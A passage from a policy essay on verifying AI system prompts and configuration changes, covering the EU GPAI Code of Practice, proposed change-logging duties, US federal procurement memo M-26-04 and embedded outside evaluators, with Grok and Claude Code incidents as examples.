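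A company that runs one model in several products has several prompts, but Measure 7.1 refers only to "the system prompt". *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a brief for the research organisation GovAI, argues that signatories must provide the prompt for every product of their own that uses the model. Its best evidence is that xAI's chat prompt for Grok 4 included an instruction to take a non-partisan view of loaded political questions, while its API prompt did not. An official who had seen only one of them would misjudge how xAI was guarding against manipulation. Chan's reading is sensible, but it is one researcher's view, not the AI Office's.

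Chan also argues that the prompts companies submit must match those in use, and cites Grok's antisemitic posts as an example of how they might not. He suggests that the AI Office could ask companies whether their submissions are current, compare them with extracted prompts, and request documents on how a company prevents unauthorised changes. Asking whether submissions are current would produce another assurance from the company, and Chan warns that extracted prompts may be unreliable. The documents would be more useful, since an official could ask to see the code review process that somebody at xAI bypassed in May 2025.

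Timing is a bigger weakness. Signatories have to update a report when something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable, such as new tools or a serious incident. Otherwise, they have to update reports only for their most capable models, at least every six months. An ordinary prompt edit need not trigger an update. The Future of Life Institute counted three prompt entries for Claude Opus 4 in the six months after its release, and a company could make all its edits between reports. If the company also logged fingerprints, officials could tell when their copy was out of date and ask for the new one.

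The rules on serious incidents may be more useful than Measure 7.1 for explaining a particular episode. Signatories must give the AI Office a root cause analysis, including the inputs that contributed to the model's output. For a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, the initial report is due within 15 days, the causal analysis can follow later, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a case like Grok's met the definition of a serious incident, which isn't certain, officials would be entitled to the kind of detail that xAI's public statement lacked. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, including requests for information and for access to models.

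#### A duty to disclose changes

Abraham and Bucknall want companies to disclose changes as they make them. Under their proposal, a company would have to log, within a fixed period, any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval system, routing policy, tools, tokenizer or the amount of computing the model may spend on an answer. Larger shifts in behaviour would require new documentation, and new dangerous capabilities would require a full evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall present their numerical thresholds as illustrations and don't say how long the logging period should be.

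Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 show what a duty to report changes would add. Anthropic would have had to log the lower reasoning effort on 4 March and the length limits on 16 April, so users could have compared those dates with their complaints. The bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning would probably not have been logged, because Anthropic didn't know about it. xAI's retired lines might have gone unreported for the same reason. A company can report only the changes it knows it has made, but an automatic fingerprint also detects accidental ones.

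Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. Experiments would be difficult to handle, since a company that tests dozens of small variations a week could either fill the log with trivial entries or claim that a test on 1% of users isn't a change. Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, because a company could otherwise log a change and forbid customers to measure its effect.

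#### American procurement

The United States government has some leverage as a customer. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies what to request when they buy language models. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Every solicitation must ask for the acceptable use policy, the model or system documentation, resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs, but this list does not include system prompts.

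Prompts come up in an optional second tier, for agencies that decide they need more. These agencies can ask about the instructions that govern how a model answers when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and can ask a reseller to disclose any system prompts or classifiers it has added. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as weights, and a reluctant vendor might argue that its prompt counts as such data.

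One of the memo's principles gives vendors a reason to publish their prompts. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor could argue that a partisan instruction in a published prompt meets that condition.

The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for applying the memo to its own contracts. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. That criticism also applies to prompts, because an agency that asks for one gets a document from the vendor and cannot check it against the running system. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

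#### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The pledges were part of a debate about how fast to develop AI, and prompts were not the main concern. But an embedded evaluator could pick a chat at random, read everything the model received, and compare it with the published prompt, which no one outside the company can do. The evaluator could also ask staff to run an ablation on the full configuration and watch them do it.

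The value of this check depends on the evaluator's access and independence. The EU's Code counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, which might exclude someone on the company's payroll. The evaluator would need access to the servers that run the chatbot, not just to models before release. It would also need saved copies of what the model received, because an evaluator who arrived at nine o'clock on 8 July 2025 would have missed the first ten hours of the X bot's faulty update.
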